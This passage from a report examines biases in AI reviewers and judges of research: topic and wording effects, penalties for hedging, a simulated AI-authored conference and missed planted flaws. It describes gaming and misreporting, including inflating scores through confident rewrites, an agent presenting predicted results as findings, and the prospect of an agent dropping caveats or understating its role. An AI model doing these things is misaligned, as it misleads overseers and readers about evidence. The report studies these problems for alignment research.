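One of the printed proposals shows what such a vote can miss. It follows up a paper which found that a common kind of reinforcement learning narrows the range of answers a model gives. Thinker proposed rewarding the model for exploring answers it was unsure about, and wrote the abstract as if the experiments had already succeeded. According to the abstract, the method lowers "answer-level entropy", a measure of how varied the answers are, even further than standard training does. That is strange for a method meant to widen the range,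 although overall variety could fall while the variety of correct answers rose. All three models voted for this proposal, which Gemini 3 Pro called "better-branded", and their summarised reasons don't mention the problem.

In another example, about financial reasoning, the winning proposal was MarketFlow. Z.ai's model GLM-5 listed its "alignment with current research trends" as a strength. This was relevant because the question was again about citations, but the generator was learning from a reward based on the same question.

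### Picking the best of a hundred

A small fashion bias can have a large effect once people select on the score. Suppose an evaluator's score has three parts:

score = q + b·f + noise

Here *q* is a proposal's quality, *f* is its fashionability, and *b* is how many points the score gains when fashionability rises by one and quality stays the same. Let *b* be 0.3. Quality, fashionability and noise are independent and normally distributed with a mean of 0. Quality and noise each have a standard deviation of 1, and fashionability has a standard deviation of σ.

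Someone now generates 100 proposals and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of 100 normally distributed scores is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The standard deviation of the score is √(2 + 0.09σ²), and each part contributes to the winner's lead in proportion to its share of the variance. The winner's average quality and fashionability are therefore:

q of the winner = 2.51 ÷ √(2 + 0.09σ²)

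f of the winner = 2.51 × 0.3σ² ÷ √(2 + 0.09σ²)

The last column of the table shows how often the evaluator would pick the better of two random proposals:

| Evaluator and candidates | Winner's score | Winner's quality | Winner's fashionability | Pairwise accuracy on quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias (b = 0) | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 | 75% |
| b = 0.3, σ = 1 | 3.63 | 1.73 | 0.52 | 74% |
| b = 0.3, σ = 3 | 4.20 | 1.50 | 4.04 | 70% |

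When fashionability varies as much as quality, the bias hardly matters. When fashionability varies three times as much, the winner is almost eight times as fashionable and its quality is 14% lower. Its score is 16% higher, so anyone who watches only the score will think the proposals have improved. Pairwise accuracy falls by four points, a drop that a benchmark the size of TASTE would have little chance of detecting.

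The ratio of the winner's fashionability to its quality is *b*σ², which is 0.3 in the first case and 2.7 in the second. Tripling the spread multiplies this ratio by nine. Generating more proposals raises both the winner's quality and its fashionability but doesn't change the ratio.

A larger spread is realistic for AI-written research, because a model can rewrite an abstract in dozens of styles within minutes. If σ reached 10, the winner's average quality would fall to 0.76, less than half its value at σ = 1.

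Nobody has measured *b* for Scientific Judge, so the numbers only illustrate the mechanism. The loss would be smaller if fashionable proposals also tended to be better. Training the generator could make it larger, because a generator can learn to be fashionable, unlike lucky, and its next hundred proposals would then start from a higher level of *f*.

### Learning one researcher's taste

A citation count merges many people's preferences into one number. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation*, try to keep the preferences separate. Their system scores each proposal on six criteria: generality, novelty, importance, parsimony, depth and algorithmic complexity. It then estimates how much a particular researcher cares about each one. In simplified form, the researcher's preference between two proposals is

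preference = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆ + adjustments

where each *x* is the difference between the proposals on one criterion and each *w* is the weight the researcher gives it. The adjustments come from rules that apply only in certain circumstances. The system starts with weights for the research population as a whole and changes them as the researcher compares more proposals.

Two researchers can agree on how proposals score on each criterion and still prefer different ones, because they weight the criteria differently. Suppose proposal A scores two points higher than proposal B on novelty, one point lower on generality, and the same on everything else. A researcher who gives both criteria a weight of 1 prefers A, because 2 − 1 = 1. A researcher who gives novelty a weight of 0.5 and generality a weight of 2 prefers B, because 1 − 2 = −1.

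Fan and colleagues collected 15 comparisons from each of seven researchers in quantum algorithms. They report that this was enough to capture sharply different tastes, including opposite preferences between the same two proposals. In a separate trial, users went on to inspect, refine or pursue more proposals when the rankings were personalised. This is evidence that users liked the proposals, but it doesn't show whether the research would succeed.

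Individual judges could be useful for automated research because agents trained on seven researchers' tastes wouldn't all inherit one judge's biases. But a judge that copies a researcher faithfully will also copy their attachment to a favourite method.

Another feature of the system could reduce fashion bias more directly. During training, a teacher model uses the research's outcomes to revise the scoring instructions. If a proposal got a high novelty score because of unsupported claims, the revised instructions can require stronger evidence for such claims. The student model is never given the outcomes, so it can use the improved instructions on new proposals. The teacher can still reintroduce fashion bias, though, because the outcomes can include citations and community feedback as well as experimental results.

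## Topics and wording that raise AI quality scores

A judge trained on citations is likely to favour whatever attracts attention. General-purpose models have had no such training, but their ratings of research quality also vary with an article's topic and wording. Thelwall looked for such patterns in 73,489 articles that 15 life-science journals published from 2020 to 2023. Two downloadable models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and Google's Gemma 3 27B, scored every article on the UK's four-point scale, once with only the title and abstract and again with the full text.

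### Words in high- and low-scoring articles

Thelwall split the articles at the median score and compared how often each word appeared in the two halves. A word unrelated to the score should be about equally common in both. "Virus" appeared in 8.7% of the abstracts in GPT-OSS's upper half and 3.2% of those in the lower half. With almost 37,000 articles in each half, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than 0.35 percentage points. A chi-squared test turns each gap into a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least that large.

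Testing thousands of words creates false alarms. Among 10,000 words with no connection to the scores, about 500 would have a p-value below 0.05. Thelwall therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

k-th smallest p-value ≤ 0.05 × k ÷ m

The *k* words with the smallest p-values count as findings, and on average no more than about 5% of findings should be false. If only one of 10,000 words is a finding, its p-value has to be 0.000005 or less, but if 1,000 words are findings, the largest of their p-values can be as high as 0.005.

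These are some of the words that passed:

| Word in title or abstract | Upper half of GPT-OSS scores | Lower half |
|---|---|---|
| we | 55.5% | 39.1% |
| here | 12.7% | 4.3% |
| novel | 12.0% | 6.1% |
| virus | 8.7% | 3.2% |
| gene | 13.6% | 7.4% |
| cells | 18.1% | 11.0% |
| patients | 24.1% | 30.7% |
| questionnaire | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| students | 0.4% | 1.8% |

"We" and "here" were the words most strongly associated with high scores, partly because of phrases such as "Here we show". Low-scoring abstracts more often contained "was", "were" and headings such as "Objectives" and "Materials". House style may explain some of these differences, since many medical journals require headings.

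Differences between journals could also explain the topic pattern. GPT-OSS gave its highest average score, 2.69, to the journal *Viruses* and its lowest, 2.21, to *Medicina*. If *Viruses* accepts better papers, the word "virus" will be associated with high scores even if the model is unbiased. Thelwall therefore repeated the test within each journal. "We" was still associated with higher scores in 11 of the 15 journals, "novel" in five and "gene" in four. "Patients" was associated with lower scores in six and "students" in three. The association for "viruses" held in only two journals, though most of the others presumably publish little about viruses.

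In an earlier study of 122,331 articles from the UK assessment, Thelwall and others found that experts, like AI, gave higher scores to articles written in the first person and lower scores to research on education. Thelwall had no expert scores for the life-science articles, so we can't tell from the word test how much of the pattern is bias.

The pattern doesn't look much like a preference for popular topics either. Covid-19 was one of the most fashionable subjects in those years, but when Thelwall sorted the articles into 25 groups by textual similarity, GPT-OSS gave its highest average score to virus research and some of its lowest to articles about Covid-19 and health. It seems to score molecular biology higher than studies of people, although the Covid-19 articles may also have scored low because work hurried during the pandemic was weaker.

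### Two models that favour different topics

Thelwall's strongest evidence of bias comes from comparing the two models on the same articles. In simplified form, their scores are

GPT-OSS score = quality + GPT-OSS's bias on the topic

Gemma score = quality + Gemma's bias on the topic

Subtracting one model's score from another's for the same article cancels out the effect of the article's quality. If the difference still varies by topic, at least one model must be biased, and showing this doesn't require an expert's score.

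The difference between Gemma's and GPT-OSS's scores varied between articles. Thelwall split the articles at the median difference, which allows for Gemma's generally higher scores. "Virus" appeared in 7.6% of the articles that GPT-OSS scored relatively highly compared with Gemma, and in 4.6% of the rest. Gemma gave relatively high scores to machine-learning research. "Learning" appeared in 4.2% of the articles it scored relatively highly and 2.0% of the others, while "convolutional", which describes a kind of neural network often used on images, appeared in 1.1% and 0.3%. Articles that mentioned China scored relatively well with GPT-OSS.

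Some of these gaps could arise because GPT-OSS spreads its scores more widely. Its average scores for the 15 journals cover a range of 0.48 points, compared with 0.38 for Gemma. A topic that both models rate highly would then score relatively higher with GPT-OSS, even if the two models ranked every article identically. But a wider spread can't explain the result for "prevalence". That word was more common among Gemma's low-scoring articles, so a wider spread would have pushed GPT-OSS's scores for articles containing it even lower, but those scores were relatively high compared with Gemma's.

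Thelwall suggests that GPT-OSS may rate traditional machine learning less favorably than Gemma does because its training data is newer, and language models have replaced some older methods. Another possible explanation is that Gemma's training data contains more computing papers. If the first explanation is right, a model's scores partly reflect what was current when its developers collected the data.

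The comparison can't detect a bias that both models share. If each adds 0.3 points to every article on a fashionable topic, the additions cancel out. Shared bias is a realistic worry. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) studied reviews of papers submitted to the ICLR conference and found a correlation of 0.49 between different AI reviewers' scores, but only 0.15 between AI and human scores. Noise in the human scores probably accounts for some of that gap, but agreement between two AI judges is still weak evidence that either is unbiased.

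### Abstracts against full texts

The same reasoning applies when one model scores a paper from its abstract and again from its full text. A good judge's score may change with the full text, but the change shouldn't be predictable from the topic. If the full text usually lowered scores for studies with patients, the judge should have given their abstracts lower scores to begin with.

Thelwall found that both models scored full texts higher than abstracts overall, by 0.15 points with GPT-OSS and 0.25 with Gemma, but that the gain varied predictably by topic. The word "patients" appeared in 31.9% of the articles that gained least with Gemma and 22.2% of those that gained most. With GPT-OSS, machine-learning articles were among those that scored relatively better on their abstracts. Each model is therefore biased when scoring abstracts or full texts, and Thelwall thinks probably both. Giving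 a judge the full paper may change its bias without removing it.

### Long words and claims of novelty

Another study could compare AI scores with expert ones. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Which stylistic features fool ChatGPT research evaluations?*, used 99,277 articles from the UK's 2021 research assessment. They averaged scores from three OpenAI models (GPT-4o, its smaller version and GPT-5 mini), which had read only titles and abstracts. They then measured the length and readability of each abstract. Their main measure was the Flesch–Kincaid grade level, which estimates how many years of US schooling a reader needs:

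grade level = 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59

An abstract with 20 words per sentence and 1.8 syllables per word has a grade level of 13.5. At 25 words per sentence and 2.0 syllables per word, the grade level is 17.8.

ChatGPT tended to give higher scores to abstracts that were harder to read, and this link was weaker in the expert scores. For 500 articles in clinical medicine, the correlation between score and reading grade level was 0.33 for ChatGPT and 0.12 for the expert scores. In public health, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.04. A correlation of 0.33 is moderate, corresponding to about 11% of the variation in rankings. Thelwall gave all the expert scores for these articles, so they reflect one person's judgement.

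For the full set of articles, Kousha and Thelwall had only the average expert score of each university department. Abstracts with more syllables per word got higher ChatGPT scores in 28 of 34 fields, while the expert averages correlated significantly with syllables per word in only 11. Department averages hide differences between individual articles, which weakens the expert correlations and makes this contrast look larger than it is. Abstract length had no consistent effect, as longer abstracts got higher ChatGPT scores in 22 fields and lower scores in seven, including clinical medicine.

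The study is correlational, so it can't support the word "fool" in its title. An abstract about gene expression will usually have longer words than one about a student survey, so readability may partly reflect topic. But ChatGPT doesn't seem to be simply reproducing citation patterns. In the fields where it most clearly scored complex abstracts higher, the correlation between complexity and citations was generally weaker and usually negative.

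Abstracts that claim novelty also tend to score higher. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (2026), Kousha and Thelwall searched almost the same articles for 282 phrases such as "the first attempt" and "study provides new". The 17.5% of abstracts with at least one of these phrases scored 0.08 to 0.11 points higher on the four-point scale, depending on the broad research area. In 30 of the 34 fields, the gap was larger for originality than for rigour or significance. The claims themselves may raise ChatGPT's scores, but authors with original results also have more reason to call them new.

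Kousha and Thelwall also describe an experiment that separates these explanations. Language models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make their novelty claims more assertive or more cautious. Five AI reviewers generally scored the assertive versions higher than the originals and the cautious versions lower, though the size of the effect varied by reviewer.

### Jargon, richer vocabulary and confidence

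Readability formulas can't distinguish technical terms from other long words. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) counted the two separately in the abstracts of ICLR submissions and compared the counts with scores from 81,850 AI reviews, all produced by one model family with the same prompt. For submissions from 2023 to 2025, an increase from the median to the 90th percentile in general long words was associated with a score 0.094 standard deviations higher. The same increase in jargon was associated with a score only 0.019 standard deviations higher, barely distinguishable from zero. Human reviewers had by then stopped rewarding general long words. This study is correlational too, but it gives little support to the idea that jargon raises AI reviewers' scores.

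*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) ran a controlled test of how reward models judge jargon. GPT-4o wrote plain and jargon-filled versions of answers to 100 chatbot questions. In one example, a plain sentence about exercise and healthy blood pressure becomes "Physical activity facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". Four reward models disagreed with the majority of human raters on more than half of the pairs, which is slightly worse than chance.

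The training data partly explains this. When only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time, and the reward models seem to have amplified this slight preference. In the same experiments, the AI judges differed most from human preferences on length and vagueness, not jargon. Chatbot answers also differ from research papers, where a technical term is often the clearest choice.

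The experiment closest to alignment research changed the style of whole machine-learning papers. Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, took 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and had Claude Opus 5 rewrite each one in four ways. Two versions differed in the range and sophistication of their English, with one resembling native writing and the other non-native writing, though both were grammatical. The other two differed in how confidently they stated the same results. Six AI reviewers then scored each version separately. The table shows how often the two versions got different scores:

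| AI reviewer | Richer English scored higher / lower | Confident version scored higher / lower |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 17% / 14% | 20% / 8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19% / 21% | 40% / 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 33% / 32% | 36% / 27% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 24% / 19% | 52% / 9% |
| Qwen3 VL | 19% / 17% | 36% / 10% |
| GLM-4.7 | 37% / 34% | 55% / 19% |

Richer English did not significantly change any reviewer's scores. The rewrites were subtle, but the reviewers could evidently detect them. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues told GPT-5.5 to give weight to style, it preferred the richer version 6.8 times as often as the simpler one. The lack of effect on scores makes it less likely that sophisticated vocabulary itself causes the higher scores in the correlational studies, at least with newer models.

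All six reviewers scored confident wording above cautious wording. For 21% of the papers, Sonnet 4.6 gave an accepting score to the confident version but not the cautious one, while the reverse happened for 2.8%. Most of the effect seems to be a penalty for hedging, because all six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were rather extreme, with 13.6 hedging words such as "may" and "likely" per thousand words, compared with 1.5 in the originals.

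Both versions had the same methods and data, though a reviewer could reasonably treat heavy hedging as a sign that the authors doubt their results.

Authors can cheaply exploit an AI reviewer's preferences. When Baumann and colleagues had a language model rewrite 60 papers, AI reviewers' scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale, at a cost of about $0.25 per paper. Some rewrites changed more than style, adding interpretations that the experiments didn't support.

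### How much applies to alignment research

The topic results are weak evidence about which alignment topics an AI judge would favour. Machine-learning articles in life-science journals often describe training a program to classify medical images, so the fact that Gemma scores them generously doesn't show how it would score work on deceptive models. If the preference for molecular biology over questionnaires reflects a broader preference for research on mechanisms, a judge might overrate research on models' internal workings and underrate studies of how people use them, but this is a guess that none of these studies tests.

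GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 are also much weaker than the best current models. Thelwall notes that larger models seem to differ less from one another than smaller ones. Two leading models might therefore disagree less, but comparing them would not reveal a bias they share.

The results on wording are more relevant, because ICLR papers resemble empirical alignment papers and several of the AI reviewers were fairly recent models. These results suggest that replacing "found 71%" with "71% recall", as in the invented abstracts about coding agents, would do little to raise a paper's score. Describing the failure on a second agent more confidently could raise it more.

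A penalty for hedging would be especially harmful in alignment research. The most important sentence in a safety study may be a warning that its result might not hold for a more capable model. Training an automated researcher on scores from a judge like Sonnet 4.6 could teach it to omit that warning.

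## A simulated conference with AI authors and AI reviewers

In automated research, one model will often write a paper and another will score it in peer review. Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) simulated a conference that worked this way in *LLM-REVal*. The AI reviewers scored AI-written papers above human-written ones on the same topics, but a small group of human readers didn't share that preference.

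### Writing and reviewing the papers

The human-written papers were 100 ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics. Six topics were about language models (reasoning, in-context learning, code generation, evaluation, fine-tuning and hallucination). The others were continual learning, image generation with diffusion models, attention in transformers and self-supervised learning.

Li and colleagues gave a research agent the keywords of the human papers and had it write matching AI papers. The agent, built on two DeepSeek models, searched the literature, ranked its ideas, planned an experiment and wrote each paper section by section in the official ICLR template. It also deleted any reference it couldn't trace to a real source.

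The agent predicted the results of the experiments instead of running them, because models' coding ability was limited and real experiments would have taken too long. The AI papers therefore presented guesses as findings. A reviewer who knew this should have rejected all of them, since they had no evidence for their conclusions.

DeepSeek-R1 played every role in the review. Three reviewers scored each paper from 1 to 10, simulated authors replied, the reviewers scored it again, and an area chair added a seventh score. Papers with an average of 6 or more were accepted. In one printed example the average was

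(6 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 5 + 5 + 5) ÷ 7 = 5.14

so the paper failed. An AI model then revised the failed papers in response to the reviews and resubmitted them, for up to six rounds in total.

To validate the reviewer, Li and colleagues ran it on 100 submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted and half rejected. It predicted 73.7% of the decisions correctly, and its scores had a correlation of 0.50 with those of human reviewers. Both figures overstate how well the reviewer works, because the test left out the borderline papers that are hardest to judge. The rejected papers had official scores of 1 to 4 and the accepted ones 6 to 9.

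Agreement was lower on a less selective set of papers. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six models review 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, the main reviewing system for conferences on language processing. They compared each AI score with the closest human score for the same paper. Even so, GPT-5.4's correlation averaged only 0.25 across five prompts and reached 0.38 with the best one. Always guessing 2.5 on the five-point scale gave a smaller average error (0.68 points) than GPT-5.4 did across the prompts (0.76). The correlation between human reviewers of the same paper was also low, at 0.26.

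Li and colleagues also validated their reviewer only on human papers, so the test couldn't show whether it treats AI papers the same way.

### AI papers won two comparisons in three

In the first round, the reviewer clearly preferred the AI papers:

| | Human papers | AI papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.94 | 6.21 |
| Same-keyword comparisons won | 26% | 66% |
| Accepted | 49% | 78% |

The remaining 8% of comparisons were ties. A result this lopsided would almost never occur by chance. The average scores differ by less than 0.3 points, but they fall on opposite sides of the acceptance threshold of 6, so the acceptance rates differ by 29 percentage points. On three of the topics, versions of ChatGPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 also gave the AI papers higher average scores, by 0.18 and 0.35 points.

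This preference is hard to interpret because the AI papers' results were predicted. Human authors had to report what happened in their experiments, including disappointing results, while the agent was free to predict cleaner ones. A reviewer that treated both sets of numbers as real might prefer the AI papers for their results, even if their prose had no effect on its judgment.

Li and colleagues then asked people to compare the papers in the 15 pairs where the AI paper had the largest lead, about 0.8 points on average. The 13 judges had at least graduate-level training in computer science. Seven had reviewed papers before, and three were co-authors of the study. Two judges read each pair independently, without knowing which paper an AI had written. Overall, the judges preferred the human paper in 56.7% of judgements and the AI paper in 33.3%.

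People preferred the human paper in 17 judgements and the AI paper in 10, with three ties. A fair coin would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in four, so this is weak evidence that people preferred the human papers. It is better evidence that they didn't share the AI reviewer's preference, since the reviewer had favoured the AI paper in all 15 pairs. But choosing the most extreme pairs also selects pairs where the reviewer's scores were off by chance, so people might have agreed with it more often on the full set.

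The human papers may also have been at a disadvantage in this test. Li and colleagues removed these papers' figures and appendices, along with the text that referred to them, to hide obvious clues about authorship.

### What revision changed

After the first round, the agent revised 35 human papers and 22 AI papers that had scored below 6. The average score rose from 5.66 to 6.02 for the human papers and from 5.79 to 6.09 for the AI papers. By the third round the reviewer had accepted every AI paper, but 5% of the human papers still failed after five revisions.

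Some of this improvement would probably have happened without any revision. Some papers score below 6 by chance, and those will tend to score higher on a second review. Consistent with this, scores for the revised AI papers rose less when the reviewing model hadn't been used to select papers for revision. DeepSeek's average rose by 0.30 points, while Qwen3's rose by 0.19, ChatGPT-4o's by 0.10 and Gemini 2.5's not at all. The revisions also followed DeepSeek's advice, which could also explain part of its larger increase.

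Li and colleagues report that the revisions did improve 81 of the 174 issues that rewriting could have resolved, counting an issue only if two co-authors agreed.

Hatzel and colleagues tested repeated revision on their much larger set of papers. Qwen3.6-35B both reviewed and edited each paper over ten rounds, and under some conditions the overall score rose for 36% of the papers. They also question whether the rewrites by Baumann and colleagues were cosmetic, since the prompt didn't strictly forbid deeper changes.

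### A preference for AI-style prose

Li and colleagues identify two biases that could explain their results. The first is a preference for the way AI models write. To look for it, they measured the language of all 200 papers and calculated how each feature correlated with the review score:

| Feature | Human papers | AI papers | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 5,548 | 4,615 | −0.19 |
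| Different words as a share of all words | 26% | 43% | 0.28 |
| Reading grade level | 11.5 | 13.3 | 0.19 |
| Ratio of subordinate clauses | 0.033 | 0.023 | −0.27 |

These correlations are weak, and they would appear even if the reviewer ignored language. The calculation combines human and AI papers, and the AI papers scored higher, so any feature more common in AI papers, even a font, will tend to correlate with the score.

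A second experiment is more convincing because it comes close to measuring fashion bias directly. An AI model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping their content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, an increase almost as large as the original gap between human and AI papers.

This result calls for caution because AI rewriting can change content unintentionally, as it did for Baumann and colleagues. The polished papers also started with a lower average score (5.69) than the human papers as a whole (5.94). If Li and colleagues chose papers with low scores for polishing, some of the rise may again come from scores that were low by chance moving back toward the average. But they report that scores increased with the share of text reworded, which chance wouldn't explain.

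It is less clear which part of the AI style helps. Macharla Vasu and colleagues found an effect for confident wording but not for richer vocabulary, so AI polishing may help mainly by making results sound more certain. Nobody has separated confident wording from vocabulary in the *LLM-REVal* papers.

### Papers about risk, bias and failure

The second bias is against critical statements, such as those about risks, social bias or the limitations of a method. Li and colleagues noticed that low-scoring human papers were disproportionately about such subjects. They counted several dozen negative keywords in each abstract and compared the counts with the review scores. Human papers with more of these words scored lower, but AI papers with more of them scored higher. They suggest that the AI papers presented the same subjects more positively and that the reviewer rewarded this.

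This evidence is much weaker than the evidence on prose. The list of negative words includes "risk", "bias" and "attacks", but also "gap", "sparsity" and "challenging". An abstract about closing the gap on a challenging benchmark would therefore contain two negative words without criticising anything. There was also no experiment, comparable to the polishing one, that presented the same finding in both a negative and a positive tone.

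Li and colleagues also ran a sentiment analysis, which estimates how positive a text sounds. Human papers with more negative keywords tended to have higher sentiment scores but lower review scores. If a higher sentiment score means a more positive tone, as it usually does, this doesn't support the idea that the reviewer gave papers lower scores for a negative tone.

The papers that never passed are also thin evidence. There were only about five, and their average AI score in the first round was 5.49. Li and colleagues say expert reviewers considered this research valuable, but the real ICLR reviewers had given these papers only about 5 out of 10, close to the conference average, and one of the papers had been accepted.

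The printed example suggests a different explanation, which is that the AI reviewers may have marked the paper down for documenting a problem without offering a fix. The paper tested whether language models treat social groups fairly when they make predictions from tables. The reviewers called the problem important but complained that the paper mostly confirmed known biases and proposed no new remedy.

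### What this could do to alignment research

Either kind of bias would be a serious problem in alignment research, where many of the most useful papers report that a monitor misses attacks or that a model behaves well only when it detects a test. Such a paper can be valuable even if it offers no remedy, because developers need to know about the problem before they rely on the method.

A mild bias in an AI judge could distort the published record. Suppose 20 equally sound studies test a safety method, which works in ten of them and fails in the other ten. The judge accepts 80% of the successes and 50% of the failures. Readers then see eight successes and five failures, so the method appears to work in 62% of studies when the real figure is 50%.

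There is little direct evidence that AI reviewers mark down safety as a topic. *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from *LLM-REVal*, compared 12 AI reviewers with human ones on 898 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS. Most of the models were more generous than people, though for individual papers most models' scores ranged from about two points below the human average to four points above it. For ICLR 2025 papers on safety and fairness, the gap between AI and human scores was smaller or varied more between models than for fields such as causal reasoning. That could mean the models are relatively harsh on safety research, or that human reviewers are relatively kind to it.

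The case for a bias against caution is stronger. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues added only hedging words to the confident versions of their papers, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash all gave significantly lower scores. Earlier research cited by Li, Xiong and colleagues found that AI reviewers were 4.5 times as likely as people to repeat limitations that the authors had disclosed, so disclosing limitations can give an AI reviewer objections to raise.

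### Nineteen criteria

Li, Xiong and colleagues also compared what human and AI reviewers talk about. They sorted the strengths and weaknesses in each review into categories, including 19 detailed criteria such as the originality of the method and the quality of the writing. For each criterion, they calculated

gap = share of the model's comments − share of the human reviewers' comments

and did so separately for strengths and weaknesses. If 12% of the weaknesses that people listed were about writing, compared with 2% of a model's, the gap would be −10 percentage points.

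Several models gave a larger share of their praise to the originality of the problem than human reviewers did, by 21.2 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 17.7 for GPT-4o-mini and 9.5 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Llama and GPT-4o-mini also gave a smaller share to the originality of the method, by 15.8 and 14.3 points. This could reward authors for giving a familiar study a new framing, which is easier than inventing a new method. Google's Gemini models were close to the human reviewers on problem originality, and most models were close on method originality.

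Writing quality made up a smaller share of the criticism in all 12 models' reviews than in human reviews, by 5.3 to 11.8 percentage points. But most of the AI reviews were two to three times as long as the human ones, which affects the shares. A single complaint about writing is 20% of the criticism in a review that lists five weaknesses, but only about 8% in one that lists twelve.

A reviewer may be influenced by good writing even if it rarely complains about bad writing. In the experiment by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, the confident versions received more praise for their methodology, theory and contribution as well as their presentation. The change in comments about presentation barely correlated with the change in score (0.04). A separate presentation score would therefore not be enough to contain the effect of style, because style also affects the reviewer's assessment of the research.

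### Differences between model families

Some of these effects depend heavily on the model. Llama 3.3 scored ICLR 2025 papers 1.81 points higher on average than human reviewers did, while GPT-5.4 scored them 0.54 points lower. The amount of praise in the reviews also varied by model. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 ICLR reviews written by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by Qwen, 16 of 50 by GPT and 44 of 192 by people.

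General generosity in scoring matters if a developer uses a fixed threshold or compares scores from different models, though it isn't fashion bias. Complaints about missing code and data also varied by model. Their share of GPT-4.1-mini's criticism was 16.2 percentage points higher than in human reviews, while Gemini 3 Flash matched the human share exactly. The preference for confident wording was more common across models.

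### Real conferences and newer reviewers

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) looked for a preference for AI-written papers in more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML. They used vocabulary to estimate which texts had substantial AI assistance. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism towards AI-assisted papers.

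When AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper were compared, most of the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers disappeared. The remaining 0.10 points could be chance. Favouritism was not significant among accepted papers, although one analysis still found some for papers of middling quality.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards all weak papers, and that AI-assisted papers are more often weak. Suppose a lenient reviewer adds half a point to every weak paper and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of human papers are weak, the average score rises by 0.4 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 points for human papers. The reviewer appears to favour AI-assisted papers even though the scores don't depend on who wrote them.

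Leniency can't fully explain the result of *LLM-REVal*, though, because it can bring weak papers closer to strong ones but can't put them ahead. If the AI papers really were weaker, something else about them must have appealed to the reviewer, such as their prose or invented results. The real conference papers were also a different test, because they were mostly human research with some AI help.

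Newer reviewers don't seem to favour AI authorship as such. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers*, Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues (2026) took 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 and changed only the statement about how the authors had used AI. All six reviewers, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, gave lower scores when the statement said that AI had done all the work than when it said the authors had used no AI. The drop ranged from 0.22 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 writing a full review to 4.12 for Gemini 3.8 Flash giving only a rating. Statements that AI had helped with the writing, code or research made no significant difference.

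The label counts against AI papers, so any preference these reviewers have for them would have to come from the text. Leysen and colleagues didn't test whether the prose still affects the reviewers.

Because of the penalty, an agent trained on these scores could also gain by understating how much of the work it had done. When the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments and that the authors had checked each step, Argon's ratings fell by 0.48 points and Sonnet's by 0.19. A reviewer may have good reason to doubt such experiments, but Leysen and colleagues point out that these reviewers lowered their scores without checking the code or data.

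## Whether AI reviewers notice errors in papers

An AI reviewer that can tell whether a paper's evidence supports its conclusions has less need to rely on how confident the paper sounds. Researchers have tested this ability by planting errors in sound papers and by collecting papers whose authors later admitted a mistake.

A flaw can leave the score unchanged because the reviewer misses it, or because the reviewer mentions it and still marks the paper highly. The two possibilities combine as follows:

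average fall in score = share of flaws noticed × points deducted per noticed flaw

Suppose a flaw should lower a paper's score by three points out of ten. Reviewer A notices 20% of such flaws and deducts all three points, while Reviewer B notices 80% and deducts only 0.75. Both lower the scores of flawed papers by an average of 0.6 points, but A needs to check papers more carefully and B needs to deduct more for the flaws it finds. Judging by Baumann and colleagues' rewriting experiment, polishing the writing could recover most of those 0.6 points with either reviewer.

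### Breaking the link between results and conclusions

In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to make flawed versions of 133 accepted papers from AI and language-processing conferences. They consider a paper sound if its method produces its results, the results support its conclusions, and the conclusions support its main finding. The model broke one of these links at a time, producing 391 versions. In one paper, it lowered a score in a results table from 0.907 to 0.807 to undermine the conclusion drawn from it. In another, which reported a 5% gain in accuracy, it added a claim of a 7% gain that no experiment had shown. People who checked a sample of the edits agreed that 90% of them made the paper less sound.

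Any edit might change a review a little, so Dycke and Gurevych also made 540 harmless versions, with British spelling, small grammar mistakes or a different layout. The versions with errors reverse the counterfactual test for fashion bias, because they change a paper's soundness while keeping its topic and style the same.

None of about a dozen reviewing systems reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless edits. Dycke and Gurevych measured reactions by the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. Since the comments didn't change either, the systems seem to have missed the flaws rather than noticed them without lowering the score. To check that the test could detect a reaction, Dycke and Gurevych also built an artificial reviewer that always mentioned the flaw and lowered the score. Its measured reaction was more than 13 times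 as strong as that of the best real system.

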